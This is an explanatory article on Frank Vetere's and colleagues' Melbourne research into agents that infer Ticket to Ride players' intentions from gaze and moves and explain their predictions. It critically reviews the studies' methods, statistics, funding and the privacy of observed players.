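# Frank Vetere's research on human-agent interaction, intention-aware agents and explainable AI

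## Who Frank Vetere is and what the Melbourne studies set out to do

Frank Vetere is a professor of human-computer interaction at the University of Melbourne in Australia. His field studies how people use computers and how to design computers to suit them. In the late 2010s, he and colleagues in human-computer interaction and artificial intelligence studied whether software can work out what a person is planning, partly from where that person looks, and how it should tell someone else its conclusion and answer questions about it. They tested their ideas on people playing a computer version of a board game about building railways.

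The software in these studies is an artificial agent, a program that observes a situation, draws conclusions from it and acts or advises on its own initiative. Its main task is intention recognition, which *Combining Planning with Gaze for Online Human Intention Recognition* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines as using behavioural cues to infer someone's goals or future behaviour. A poker player does this when guessing an opponent's hand from the cards the opponent keeps glancing at. How the program explains its conclusions is a topic in explainable AI, the research field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them.

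### Vetere's career and the SocialNUI centre

Before joining the University of Melbourne, Vetere taught in secondary schools and then worked as a user experience engineer. According to the university's *Professor Frank Vetere* page, he was a founding member and leader of its human-computer interaction group. He was a deputy dean in the engineering and information technology faculty from 2019 to 2025 and is now Pro Vice-Chancellor, Global, a management role in the university's international strategy.

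AI is one of several strands of his research. The University of Melbourne's *Prof Frank Vetere* profile counts 256 scholarly works, and those it highlights include a study of movement training in mixed reality and two papers on interactive technology for orangutans. MPavilion's 2017 biography, *Frank Vetere*, describes his methods as human-oriented design, ethnography (close observation of people in their own settings), field studies and laboratory experiments. The AI research took a similar approach, in that the teams first studied how people do a task, then built software to do it.

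Much of that work came out of the Microsoft Research Centre for Social Natural User Interfaces, or SocialNUI, which Vetere directed until 2018. A natural user interface takes its input from voice, gesture, gaze, body movement or touch, and the centre was set up to study how such interfaces could support people's interactions with each other. Microsoft (2013) announced the opening on 5 December 2013 as a three-year, A$8 million collaboration with the university and the State Government of Victoria, with 28 dedicated positions. In the announcement, Vetere described social interfaces as "making technology work for people rather than people working for technology". The university's page lists him as the centre's director from 2004, which must be an error.

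### The collaborators

The gaze-reading agent came from a joint project between SocialNUI and the University of Melbourne's AI and Autonomy Lab. The university's *Multimodal human–agent collaboration* page lists six people on the project: Ronal Singh, Tim Miller, Liz Sonenberg, Eduardo Velloso, Joshua Newn and Vetere.

Newn was first author of the studies in which people interpret other people's gaze. One of them, *Evaluating Real-Time Gaze Representations to Infer Intentions in Competitive Turn-Based Strategy Games* (Newn, Velloso and colleagues, 2017), used the railway game to compare nine ways of drawing a player's gaze on a screen. His thesis, *Gaze-Based Intention Recognition for Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newn, 2020), covers the same line of work. Velloso had already co-written a survey of eye tracking in games. Singh was first author of the 2018 paper, which combines gaze with automated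 planning, a branch of AI that computes sequences of actions leading to a goal. Miller contributed a long review of research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Sonenberg co-authored the planning paper and had also written with Miller on explainable AI. Prashan Madumal was first author of *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019), which uses transcripts of real conversations to derive a formal model of how an explanation proceeds as a conversation. Newn and Singh then led *Designing Interactions with Intention-Aware Gaze-Enabled Artificial Agents* (Newn, Singh and colleagues, 2019), which presented players with a working assistant that combined these strands of research.

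Vetere is listed last on all of these papers, after three to five others. In this kind of research, the last place often goes to a senior member of the group, but author order doesn't show who had which idea. The claims therefore belong to the teams and can't be assumed to be Vetere's personal views.

### Who paid for the work

Two of the three main papers acknowledge defence money. Singh and colleagues list a grant from the Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of Australia's defence department, along with the Microsoft centre and two government research scholarships. Madumal and colleagues thank the same defence group, the Defence Science Institute (an initiative of the Victorian government), the Microsoft centre and a university scholarship. The third paper, by Newn and colleagues in 2019 on the assistant, names no defence body. It acknowledges the Australian government,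 the Microsoft centre and the university's Interaction Design Lab.

None of these acknowledgements mentions the funders having a role in designing the studies. It is easy to see why the military might be interested, though. *Nonverbal Communication in Human-AI Interaction*, a short overview of the whole programme by Newn, Singh and colleagues, gives air traffic control and wargaming as examples of settings where it is useful to know what others intend.

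When the centre opened, Vetere said in The Conversation's *Microsoft partners with university but industry collaboration still weak* that an advisory board and the faculty's existing expertise would determine the direction of research. He dismissed the concern that the centre would come to favour whatever research was easiest to sell, citing Microsoft's record of scholarly publication. He also acknowledged that Microsoft is a commercial company and said the centre would explore commercial uses where it could.

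### What the teams mean by human-centred

People who work or play together constantly read each other's eyes, faces and gestures, mostly without remarking on it. The 2019 assistant paper starts from this fact and from the expectation that people will increasingly work alongside artificial agents. Its premise ("we posit") is that having agents use the same nonverbal cues is an effective way to make the interaction natural. The overview paper by Newn and colleagues makes a stronger claim, that AI systems first need to harness such cues if they are to work effectively with people. That seems too strong as a general statement, since much useful software receives only typing and clicks from its users. Experiments can test the milder claim that gaze carries information an agent could use.

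Gaze is a human cue, but an eye tracker measures it much more precisely than people can in ordinary life. Someone across a table can see roughly where you are looking, whereas an eye tracker gives the coordinates on a screen many times a second. The 2017 gaze study notes that people are not used to reading gaze in this form, because they normally can't see the exact point another person is looking at.

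The other half of the position concerns explanation. Madumal and colleagues complain that much of explainable AI relies on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation, despite a large body of evidence on how people explain things. In the talk *Explainable AI*, Miller warns that explainability research risks becoming a case of "inmates running the asylum", an older jibe at programmers who design software to suit themselves. He proposes building on models from the social sciences and evaluating the results on people as well as on the technology.

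In the dialogue paper, Madumal and colleagues argue that a machine's explanations should resemble a person's. They start from an observation by the researchers Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle that people attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to intelligent software. They then assume, as their wording acknowledges, that people will want the software's behaviour explained in the same terms. They add that it is probably easier to make software imitate human explanation than to make people learn an unfamiliar kind. From this they hypothesise that explanations built on human models will be easier to understand and more likely to be accepted. The conclusion needs some care, because people can accept an explanation that is wrong. Madumal and colleagues also say that explanations should help people judge how far to trust a system, if at all, which is a harder test than acceptance.

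The dialogue paper adopts a distinction from Miller's review between two processes involved in explaining something. In the cognitive process, the explainer identifies the causes of an event (the *explanandum*, or thing to be explained) and selects a few of them as the explanation (the *explanans*). In the social process, the explainer conveys that knowledge, usually in an exchange, until the person who asked knows enough to understand the causes.

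Suppose an agent predicts that a player is building a railway towards Houston. The cognitive process of explanation might produce two reasons: the player already owns track in that direction and has repeatedly looked at the missing stretch. The social process starts when the agent gives these reasons to someone, who may disagree or want to know about Pittsburgh instead. Madumal and colleagues argue that most modern explainable AI deals with the cognitive process and does little to address the social one, which their own model covers.

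According to the project page, the project also aimed to let people who are not AI experts give an agent new knowledge while it is running, through gaze, touch, voice or gesture. The reasoning was that AI systems work from incomplete models, and people are much better at noticing when a situation is unusual. Existing planning systems relied on an expert to write in such knowledge beforehand. The main studies were narrower in scope, using gaze from an opponent who is not trying to tell the agent anything.

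### Vetere on AI in his own voice

Vetere himself appears to have made few public statements on AI. Even the popular account of the gaze research, *Looks aren't so deceiving*, came from two of his colleagues, Velloso and Miller (2018). The clearest exception is a July 2018 article he wrote with Niels Wouters, also of Melbourne, about a different project.

Wouters and Vetere (2018), in *AI scans your data to assess your character but Biometric Mirror asks*, describe an application designed to provoke discussion. It photographs a visitor's face and displays a set of personality traits, among them aggression, emotional stability and "weirdness". The application derives these traits by comparing the photograph with thousands of facial images that a crowd of people had rated, so they estimate how the public would perceive the face. Wouters and Vetere warn against drawing psychological conclusions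 from them. The application then picks one trait and prompts the visitor to imagine an insurer or a future employer receiving it.

In the article, Wouters and Vetere are concerned about "black box" algorithms, whose reasoning outsiders cannot inspect. If a system wrongly decides that someone is ineligible for a degree, and neither the data nor the rationale is available, it is unclear how that person could appeal. Wouters and Vetere suggest explainable AI, for which they credit Miller's research programme, and interfaces that show the assumptions an AI system makes. They also call for the public to take part in the debate about privacy and mass surveillance. The article proposes no particular law and does not discuss the longer-term risks of advanced AI, so it gives no basis for attributing a view on either to Vetere.

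### Wizard of Oz studies

The dialogue study used the Wizard of Oz method, a common one in human-computer interaction, in which a hidden person performs part of what participants believe a computer is doing. A hidden researcher wrote the agent's messages, while real software produced the predictions they were based on. Madumal and colleagues say they chose this method because it avoided the limits of the language software then available, and because participants respond more naturally when the conversation resembles one between people.

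For the 2019 assistant, the team also used what it calls an inverted version of the method, in which the participant plays the computer and writes messages to a user without knowing that the user does not exist. This produces many examples of how people think a computer should phrase its advice. Both versions give evidence about the design of a conversation, but they cannot show that a program could hold that conversation unaided. The dialogue study's results in particular depend on a person having chosen the words.

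### Ticket to Ride

All three main studies use the digital version of *Ticket to Ride*, a commercial board game. The board is a map of North America with railway routes joining neighbouring cities. At the start, each player receives two secret ticket cards, each naming a pair of cities, such as Dallas and New York. A player earns the points printed on a ticket by linking its two cities with an unbroken chain of routes, and loses the same number for failing to do so. Players collect cards and use them to claim routes, and can claim the parts of a chain in any order. They may also draw more tickets during the game, which ends when one side runs out of trains.

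In a two-player game only one player can claim each route, so a player can block an opponent's chain of routes by claiming one of them. If no detour remains, the blocked player loses the ticket's value instead of gaining it, a difference of twice that value. Guessing the opponent's tickets early and concealing your own are therefore both very useful. Singh and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing the game.

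The game has other advantages for research. Planning a chain of routes takes a lot of looking. Velloso and Miller point out that a player who needs to join Santa Fe to Seattle will naturally look back and forth between the two, weighing alternative paths. An attentive opponent might notice this at a table, but an online opponent sees only the moves, so researchers can add the gaze information back and observe what difference it makes. They can also check every prediction against the record of which routes players eventually claim or fail to claim.

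The same features make the game a fairly easy setting for an agent. The possible goals are pairs of cities on a fixed map, the possible steps form a short list, and each step has its own place on the screen, so looking at a route is fairly good evidence that a player is thinking about it. Few working environments are so clearly defined. Newn and colleagues name generalising to other contexts as perhaps their most prominent challenge.

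## How an agent infers a person's intentions from gaze and actions

### What people can read from an opponent's gaze

Before writing software to read a player's gaze, the Melbourne group tested whether people could do it. For the 2017 comparison of nine gaze displays, Newn and colleagues recorded four pairs of players and tracked the eyes of one player in each pair. They then showed 27 other people short clips of the games with the tracked player's gaze drawn over the board. The displays included a dot, a large ring, a line joining the places where the player's eyes had recently rested, and a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the board the player had looked at most in the past two seconds. After each clip, the spectators circled the area that seemed to interest the player and highlighted any routes they thought the player was planning to claim.

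Newn and colleagues scored these answers by precision, the share of a person's guesses that were right, and recall, the share of the right answers that the person guessed. With the heatmap, spectators reached a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.72 for areas, and 0.57 and 0.41 for routes. The ring did slightly better for routes, but the heatmap did well on both tasks and had the highest average preference ranking. Several spectators liked that it stayed on the screen for a while, which gave them time to draw a conclusion before the eyes moved on. The group used the heatmap in its later studies.

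The study had no clips without gaze, so it can't show how much the gaze added. Spectators also drew on other clues, such as the colour of the cards a player picked up. Each display appeared in only three clips, so one unusual clip could have shifted that display's score.

In *Looks can be deceiving*, Newn, Allison and colleagues (2018) made the viewer one of the players, who saw a live heatmap of the opponent's gaze. The heatmap helped players work out their opponent's plans but didn't improve their results. Studying the opponent took time and attention, and players neglected their own strategy. Those who balanced the two used the gaze for broad clues, for instance by ignoring parts of the board where the opponent had not looked. This gave the group a practical reason to have software interpret the gaze instead.

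The same study found that players who know their gaze is being tracked manipulate it to hide their intentions. *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze* (Le, Singh and Miller, 2021) lists eight strategies that Newn and colleagues identified. Some conceal the player's plan, such as avoiding looking at the routes they want or scattering their gaze over the whole board, while others suggest a false plan, such as staring at a decoy.

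How well gaze reveals a person's intentions depends on who is interpreting it. Le and colleagues cite the 2018 study as showing that even players who knew about the display could not stop giving information away. Velloso and Miller, describing the same research, say that human opponents could infer goals only when the observed player didn't know about the tracking. Both could be true if gaze still contains the information but people are bad at separating it from attempts to deceive. Hausfeld, Hesler and Goldluecke (2018) describe an earlier experiment by Foulsham and Lock that is consistent with this explanation. People could often guess someone's choice from a recording of that person's gaze. When the recorded person had tried to hide the choice, viewers guessed less accurately than people who saw no gaze, though no worse than chance.

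### Combining gaze with a planner

The software that Singh and colleagues presented in 2018 infers a player's intentions from both moves and gaze. Suppose a player starts from Santa Fe and claims the route to Denver. Oklahoma City is an unlikely destination, because there was a more direct way to get there. Seattle, Calgary and Winnipeg remain equally plausible. If the player has also been looking at the stretch between Helena and Seattle, Seattle becomes the best guess.

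Singh and colleagues distinguish distal intentions (long-term goals, such as linking two cities) from proximal intentions (nearer steps, such as claiming one route). The software assigns probabilities to both, but the main test scored its predictions of individual routes.

Other researchers had mostly used machine learning for this kind of task. In one experiment that Singh and colleagues describe, a program predicted which sandwich ingredients people would choose. Picking the ingredient the person had looked at last was correct about 65% of the time, and a trained classifier raised that to 83%. The Melbourne team didn't have enough data to train such a system and wanted to predict further ahead, so it used a planner, which needs a description of the possible goals and actions but no training examples.

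The main formula is:

P(intention | actions, gaze) ∝ P(actions | intention) × P(intention | gaze)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The software calculates the right-hand side for every candidate intention, then scales the results so that they add up to one. The last term is the prior, the probability of an intention based on gaze alone. The term before it measures how well the player's moves so far fit that intention.

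This form assumes that, for a given intention, where the player looked gives no further information about which moves the player made. Bayes' rule strictly requires the probability of the actions given both the intention and the gaze, but Singh and colleagues drop the gaze from that term. To make the assumption more reasonable, they exclude looks at a route once the player has claimed it. They accept that the two kinds of evidence are not entirely independent, since the player's long-term goal drives both and past moves influence where people look. If someone claims one link towards Seattle and then checks the next, the two clues partly repeat each other, but the formula counts both in full.

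**The prior from gaze.** The software divides the screen into targets, such as routes and cards, and records fixations, periods of at least 60 milliseconds in which the eyes rest on one target. Each target then gets a score:

score = log(0.8 × total looking time + 0.2 × number of fixations × 60 ms)

Multiplying the number of fixations by 60 ms puts it on a similar scale to the looking time, which has a weight of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for fixations. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the priors.

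The logarithm prevents a route that the player studied for a long time early on from dominating the predictions long after the player has lost interest in it. Singh and colleagues considered giving less weight to older looks but decided against it because people may stop looking at a route once they have settled on it.

For each pair of cities, the planner finds the best plan that includes the routes the player already owns, and the best plan that need not include them. If the two plans are similar, the player's moves fit the goal of connecting those cities. The planner does this once for the shortest path and once for the fewest turns, since a player might be aiming for either.

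The general formula in the paper makes the probability of the actions proportional to the "cost difference" between the two plans. Read literally, this would favour worse plans, because a plan further from the best one has a larger cost difference. The surrounding text shows that Singh and colleagues intend the opposite. In the game, they define the measure as the number of routes that the two plans share, so a higher value means a better fit. Counting shared routes also suits a game in which players can claim the parts of a path in any order. However, it probably favours plans that link distant cities, because they contain more routes that could overlap.

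### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They compare two routes, using natural logarithms.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Total looking time | 3,000 ms | 600 ms |
| Fixations | 10 | 3 |
| Fixations × 60 ms | 600 | 180 |
| Weighted total | 2,520 | 516 |
| Logarithm of the total | 7.83 | 6.25 |
| Prior from gaze | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Routes shared by the two plans | 1 | 3 |
| Final probability | 0.29 | 0.71 |

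Route B is clearly more probable, although the player spent five times as long looking at A. The logarithm reduces a ratio of nearly five to one in the weighted totals to priors of 0.56 for A and 0.44 for B. Without it, the priors would be 0.83 and 0.17, and A would be more probable, at 0.62 to 0.38.

The scores also depend on the unit of time. If the software measured looking time in seconds, B's score would be negative and couldn't be a probability. Zero has no logarithm, so the formula can't score a route the player has never looked at, but the team gave the planner only routes the player had looked at. This filter may account for much of the benefit of gaze, since it removes some candidates while the logarithm gives the rest similar scores. Singh and colleagues didn't test the filter and the scoring separately.

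### How well the model predicted routes

For the test, 20 pairs of players competed at *Ticket to Ride* in separate rooms. One player in each pair saw a live heatmap of the other's gaze. The team then ran its software on recordings of the observed players, once with gaze data and once without. For each prediction, the software listed the ten most likely options out of 79, and a guess counted as correct if it matched a route the player claimed. The team also scored shorter lists.

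| Guesses per prediction | Precision with gaze | Precision without gaze | Recall with gaze | Recall without gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 47% | 50% | 34% |
| 5 | 63% | 35% | 44% | 24% |
| 1 | 55% | 23% | 37% | 16% |

Gaze helped at every list length. With ten guesses, it improved accuracy in 16 of the 20 games, made no difference in three and reduced it in one. Precision was lowest for the single top guess, which is odd because a program's first choice is normally its most reliable. The software may have been better at picking out a group of relevant routes than at ranking them.

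Velloso and Miller describe the 55% and 23% as the shares of next moves that the software predicted correctly. That seems too strong, because Singh and colleagues write that they were not trying to predict the next move. They explain that players usually have several routes in mind and may not yet have the cards to claim a particular one.

With gaze, the software also identified routes earlier, on average 327 seconds before the player claimed them, compared with 233 seconds without it. The extra minute and a half leaves time for several more turns in a game that lasts about 21 minutes. Computing time was about the same, at 76 milliseconds with gaze and 79 without.

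The model leaves out some of what players do, including blocking. In the one game where gaze made the predictions less accurate, both players were trying to block each other and their intentions changed quickly, so earlier gaze became misleading. The model also assumes that the observed player always holds wild cards, which can stand in for any colour. This reduces the problem to finding paths on a map, but the model can then predict a route that the player lacks the cards to claim.

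Another limit is that the observed players had little reason to disguise their gaze, because they knew the researchers were recording it but not that their opponent could see it. Singh and colleagues also assume in the model that nobody uses gaze to deceive, and they left deception for later work.

### The 2020 extension and deceptive gaze

Singh, Miller and colleagues developed the model further in a 2020 journal article, *Combining gaze and AI planning for online human intention recognition*. According to Le and colleagues, this version used a fixation threshold of 200 milliseconds and added a function for foveal vision, the small central area in which people see sharply. A look counts most towards whatever is at its centre and progressively less towards things further away. The 2018 version credited each look to a single target.

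The journal article also used recordings of players who tried to mislead their opponent, knowing that the opponent could see their gaze. In 2018, Velloso and Miller had already mentioned unpublished results suggesting that such tricks fool AI less than they fool people. Le and colleagues, working at Melbourne without Vetere, later tested the team's basic gaze-and-actions formula on recordings of 40 players, and their results only partly support that claim.

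One measure combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1. On this measure, the formula scored 0.46 when players looked around naturally and 0.31 when they were being deceptive, barely better than the 0.30 for a model that ignored gaze. The other measure was the average probability given to the routes that players really claimed. The formula still did much better than the model without gaze on this measure, scoring 0.45 against 0.12.

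Le and colleagues then built a model that accounts for deception. Ordinary fixations last around 300 milliseconds, so the model treats longer looks as a possible sign of deception. Once a player looks at a target for more than 350 milliseconds, its "honesty degree" falls quickly towards zero. The model lowers the probability of that target and gives some weight to other targets that the player could have seen out of the corner of the eye. It also drops the logarithm, on the assumption that a deceptive player chooses the real goal early, which would make the first looks the most reliable.

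The new model scored 0.74 on natural gaze and 0.95 on deceptive gaze, which is surprising because players should be harder to read when they are trying to mislead. The scoring may explain this. The wrong answers included card displays and player profiles as well as routes, and people often look at displays and profiles without planning to claim anything. A penalty on long looking would rank these lower and raise the score, whether or not the model had detected any deception.

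Gaze helped less in a simpler experiment, in which Le and colleagues asked 30 people to steer a vehicle across a grid to one of several possible goals. When participants tried to mislead with both their moves and their eyes, the older formula scored 0.28, compared with 0.43 for actions alone. The new model also scored 0.43, so adding gaze did not improve accuracy, though the new model reached the right answer sooner. Le and colleagues suggest that participants could remember where their goal was, so they had little need to look at it. A railway network across North America is much harder to remember. If they are right, gaze is most useful in tasks where people must keep looking to plan.

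### Gaze-based intention recognition since then

Most work in this field predicts actions only a moment ahead. *Gaze-based intention estimation*, a 2023 review, reports that when people handle objects, their eyes typically reach the next object between half a second and a second before their hand does. A robot can use that interval to prepare. The review leaves out systems that recognise whole plans, because predicting that far ahead from gaze and movement also requires a planner and some model of the other person's mind. The Melbourne software is one of these systems, which is why it can give minutes of warning.

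Other researchers have also found that gaze helps an agent predict intentions earlier. *Intention Estimation via Gaze for Robot Guidance in Hierarchical Tasks* describes a virtual robot that uses a person's movements and gaze to guide them through a task. Adding gaze improved the precision of the robot's guidance, and improved its timing even more. The robot performed nearly as well as one controlled by a hidden human.

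Two members of the Melbourne team applied the idea to medicine. In *Towards a Gaze-Informed Movement Intention Model for Robot-Assisted Upper-Limb Rehabilitation*, Crocher, Singh, Newn and colleagues (2021) propose a preliminary model for robots that help patients exercise an arm. The model uses gaze to estimate where the patient intends to move. They note that clinics had not yet adopted such methods, probably because head-mounted eye trackers are impractical and the algorithms don't transfer well to new settings.

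Researchers still study what gaze reveals about game players, though not always to predict their plans. Cao and Sweetser's *Strategic Gaze* (2026) compares how players with different outcomes divide their attention between parts of the screen.

With a large language model, an agent can infer intentions without a list of every possible one. In *MindEye-OmniAssist*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a robot to help people with limited use of their arms. A vision model identifies the objects in view, and a neural network trained on eye movements predicts which of them the user wants to interact with. The system then sends the names of those objects to the language model DeepSeek-R1 and asks for up to three things the user might want to do. For example, coffee, a cup and a kettle suggest making coffee. The language model never receives the gaze data. Its general knowledge of what people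 do with objects replaces the map and the planner in the Melbourne system.

The robot then asks aloud whether it has understood, and the user looks down to agree or up to refuse. This is easier than inferring intentions in *Ticket to Ride*, because the user is trying to communicate and can correct a wrong guess before the robot acts. In 55 trials, the system recognised the intention 52 times and produced a correct plan for 50 of those. It completed 41 of the tasks, so most failures happened while the robot arm was carrying out the plan.

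## How an agent tells one person what another intends

An agent that has inferred a player's plan still has to convey it in a form a busy person can use. For the 2019 assistant, Newn and colleagues compared three things the agent could share with the assisted player. It could show the opponent's raw gaze as a live heatmap and leave the player to interpret it. It could also send only a prediction, for example that the opponent is building towards New Orleans, or a prediction together with the behaviour that led to it.

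### Why the team tried written messages

In the group's 2018 experiment, the heatmap took up some of the players' attention. Newn and colleagues attribute this to the display's constant movement and to players not being used to seeing someone's gaze on a screen. More opponents would also add more heatmaps to the same board. The team expected written messages to take up less attention because they appear only occasionally and the software has already done the interpreting.

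The messages were meant to make the agent transparent and to improve situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. Newn and colleagues argue that people who can't see how an agent reaches its conclusions may trust it less and stop using it, and that explanations may help. They also recognise that an explanation fails if it leaves out essential information, and that too much detail adds to the player's cognitive workload.

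### How people word a prediction

The team ran its inverted Wizard of Oz study to find out how an agent should word its messages. Twenty people did the agent's job for an imaginary teammate. The researchers told each participant that two people in other rooms were about to play *Ticket to Ride*, and made the participant wait for a fixed start time. The supposedly live game was a recording from the 2018 experiment with a heatmap of one player's gaze, and each participant saw a different game.

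Participants typed a prediction and an explanation into separate boxes of a chat program, which accepted a message only if both boxes contained text. The program imitated a busy player by automatically sending short replies such as "Hmmm ok" or not replying.

The 20 participants wrote 249 messages, between 4 and 23 each. The researchers removed small talk and pure advice, and split messages that contained two predictions, which left 246 to analyse. They reduced the predictions to 45 basic formats, such as "from one city to another through a third", then merged the similar ones. In some explanations, participants wrote only that the opponent was looking at certain routes. In fuller ones, they mentioned where, when or how often. Participants also hedged with phrases like "I think" and "maybe", so the team decided the agent should express uncertainty in words and name an alternative route when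 two plans were about equally likely.

The resulting template starts with a prediction and adds up to three kinds of reason. This is a paraphrase of the team's own example:

| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The opponent is building from Washington to New Orleans via Nashville, in the south-east. |
| Past actions | They already own part of this route. |
| Gaze | They keep looking at the stretch between Raleigh and Little Rock. |
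| Likely next action | They will probably claim Nashville to Raleigh next. |

In their short overview of the programme, Newn and colleagues give a formula for choosing the reasons in an explanation. Every explanation mentions gaze. The agent adds past actions if it has observed any, or the next action if one is likely, and gives all three reasons "otherwise". Read literally, this means the agent would give all three when it has no past or next action to report. The example suggests that they meant "otherwise" to cover cases where both are available.

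Gaze appears in every explanation because participants relied on it heavily. The set-up encouraged this, since they had practised on four clips that showed the gaze display. The researchers had also asked them to build their teammate's trust by being transparent about their reasoning. The study is therefore good evidence of how people phrase explanations on request, but it can't show that a player wants one mid-game.

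Some participants sent as many messages as they could for fear of missing something important, while others sent fewer and thought harder about each. Newn and colleagues compared these habits to the fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and used both in the design of the next study.

### Testing the assistant during a game

In the second study, 30 pairs of players played three rounds each, and the assisted player had a different kind of help in each round. The team varied the order between pairs to limit the effect of practice.

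| Condition | What the assisted player received | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze visualisation | A live heatmap of the opponent's gaze | Continuously |
| Detailed predictions | The opponent's likely plan, with reasons | Every two minutes |
| Abstract predictions | The opponent's likely plan only | Every minute |

The predictions came from the group's planning software, which had recognised plans more accurately than human observers on earlier recordings. A hidden researcher assembled the messages according to a set of rules, with the help of a graph of the ten most likely plans that used thicker lines for routes appearing in more of them. The rules left the researcher less freedom than the hidden person had in the dialogue study, but the software still did not send messages to the player directly.

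Assisted players knew that the AI was using their opponent's gaze and moves. The opponents didn't know that anyone was receiving this information, as was also the case in the 2018 test of the software.

Newn and colleagues had expected the agent to reduce cognitive workload, but it didn't, and it made no difference to how well people played. Players' questionnaire ratings didn't differ significantly between the three conditions, though average reported workload was highest with the heatmap and ratings of distraction fell as the amount of information fell. The median rating was 6 out of 7 for how well players understood the predictions and 5 for how reliable they found them. Newn and colleagues suggest that some predictions were wrong, came too late to act on or repeated what the player had already guessed.

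At the end, players ranked the heatmap as the most demanding of the three kinds of help, but also as the most useful and the one they most preferred. Again, the differences were not significant.

The only clear difference was in fixations longer than 500 milliseconds, which the team used as a sign of deeper thought. These lasted longer with detailed messages than with either alternative. Newn and colleagues acknowledge that players may simply have needed time to process the messages. Pupil activity, the team's other physical measure of workload, did not differ significantly.

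### What players liked and disliked

The interviews help explain why people might prefer the most demanding kind of help. A heatmap is drawn on the board itself, so a player can see at a glance which region interests the opponent. It is always available, and some players said they could ignore it when they wanted to. Sixteen of the 30 players found it informative, but ten called it distracting, and a few said it was hard to think about both players' strategies at once.

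To use the written predictions, players had to find the cities on the map. Ten of the 30 players said they had to spend time working out what the messages meant, mostly because they didn't know the map well, and only 17 had played the game before. Other players disliked how messages popped up and interrupted their thinking. Players generally preferred the abstract messages to the detailed ones because they were quicker to read.

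Some players did value details such as how long an opponent had been looking at an area or which other path the opponent might take. One player found predictions of long routes more useful for strategy than predictions of short ones. The messages also drew some players' attention to parts of the board they had overlooked.

Players found the predictions less useful later in the game, when the opponent's track already revealed much of the plan. The agent couldn't predict blocking, and one player couldn't tell from its messages whether the opponent had abandoned an earlier plan. The agent also kept reporting plans that didn't affect the assisted player.

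### How positive were the results?

Newn and colleagues call their findings a "positive account" of people interacting with such an agent, and conclude that the agent can make players aware of an opponent's intentions without the distraction of a heatmap. The understanding scores and many of the comments support part of this conclusion, because most players could follow the messages and some found them helpful. The evidence that messages work better than a heatmap is weak, since players tended to rank the heatmap higher and the measured differences in distraction were not significant.

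The results don't show that the messages were as informative as the heatmap, either. A non-significant difference means the data could not rule out chance. To show that two conditions are practically equal, researchers have to decide how small a difference would be negligible and then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Workload could likewise have been somewhat higher or lower with the agent. Awareness is even harder to judge because the team relied on players' own ratings of how well they could tell what their opponent intended.

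The choice of statistical tests makes this problem worse. Newn and colleagues report using the Kruskal-Wallis and Mann-Whitney tests for most of their comparisons. These tests are meant for separate groups of people, but the same 30 people experienced all three conditions. A test for repeated measurements compares each person with themselves, so it is less likely to miss a real effect when people differ a lot from one another. The team did use one, the Friedman test, for the rankings.

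The long fixations seem to be another exception. The reported values (W = 0, Z = 4.78) match a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test, on 30 people who all changed in the same direction. That would mean every player had longer fixations with detailed messages than with either the heatmap or abstract messages. Such a uniform result is unusual, although reading longer messages could produce it.

Abstract messages were also shorter than detailed ones and arrived twice as often, so the study can't separate the effect of leaving out the reasons from the effect of more frequent updates. A fairer test of explanations would send both kinds of message at the same rate.

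The assisted players had help in every round. Their opponents played without help, and the team calls them a control group, but they were different people with different tasks. The study therefore can't show whether any of the three kinds of help was better than none.

The research procedure may have caused some of the distraction. In every condition, players had to rate the information they received on a slider that appeared on the screen, and explain their rating aloud. They also had to talk through their strategy as they played. Someone using the agent outside a laboratory would have fewer interruptions.

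The thesis *Towards Proactive Support for Human Robot Collaboration* describes CueSense, a system that tracks gaze and gestures during simulated search-and-rescue missions. In user studies, it improved performance and reduced mental workload. CueSense uses these cues to support the person it is working with, whereas the Melbourne assistant gave players extra information about someone else. This may partly explain the difference in workload, but the tasks were also very different.

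### What the team proposed to change

Newn and colleagues propose drawing the predicted route on the board with a short written note. This would keep the main advantage of the heatmap, its position on the map, while leaving the interpretation to the software. One player had already suggested highlighting the route.

They also want the agent to track what its user already knows. It could then omit that information, mention only plans that affect the user and adjust the amount of detail. To judge what is relevant, the agent would need to infer the user's intentions as well as the opponent's. For example, a player building along the west coast probably doesn't need a prediction about Florida yet.

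The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) describes a later paper in which Newn added a third requirement, awareness of the user's mental state. An agent would use signs of attention and cognitive load to decide whether and when to interrupt. This addresses the complaints about pop-ups but requires more monitoring of the person receiving help.

### The smart-glasses proposal

The team also considered agents that would help the person whose gaze they read. In *AI-mediated gaze-based intention recognition for smart eyewear* (2019), Newn, Tag and three colleagues, with Vetere as last author, propose putting an intention-recognising agent into smart glasses. The glasses would "discreetly identify the user's intentions" during everyday activities, and the agent would offer help without being asked.

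Zhou, Newn and colleagues (2019) suggest simple displays for such glasses in *Ubiquitous Smart Eyewear Interactions using Implicit Sensing and Unobtrusive Information Output*, a companion paper that Vetere did not co-write. An arrow could guide a cyclist, or a small light could signal a message. They list privacy and distraction among possible reasons few people wear smart glasses. They also note that small sensors can collect data without the wearer's awareness, and present this as a design opportunity.

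Companies have since pursued similar ideas. Google Research's *Sensible Agent* (2025) is a framework for assistants in augmented reality, which overlays digital information on the user's view of the world. The assistants are meant to anticipate what users want so that they don't have to give spoken commands, which can be awkward around other people.

### The privacy of the person observed

Smart glasses would at least benefit the wearer. In the railway game, the observed player gains nothing from the tracking and loses the secrecy that the strategy depends on. The researchers had told both players that they would record physiological signals for later analysis. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, including its mild deception, but the observed players had not knowingly agreed to let another player benefit from their gaze during the game.

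Newn, Singh and colleagues (2019) write in *Combining Implicit Gaze and AI for Real-Time Intention Projection* that gaze "inadvertently leaks our unspoken intentions to others". Yet the design considerations in the group's main 2019 paper cover presentation, context, nonverbal communication and explanation, but not the observed person's consent.

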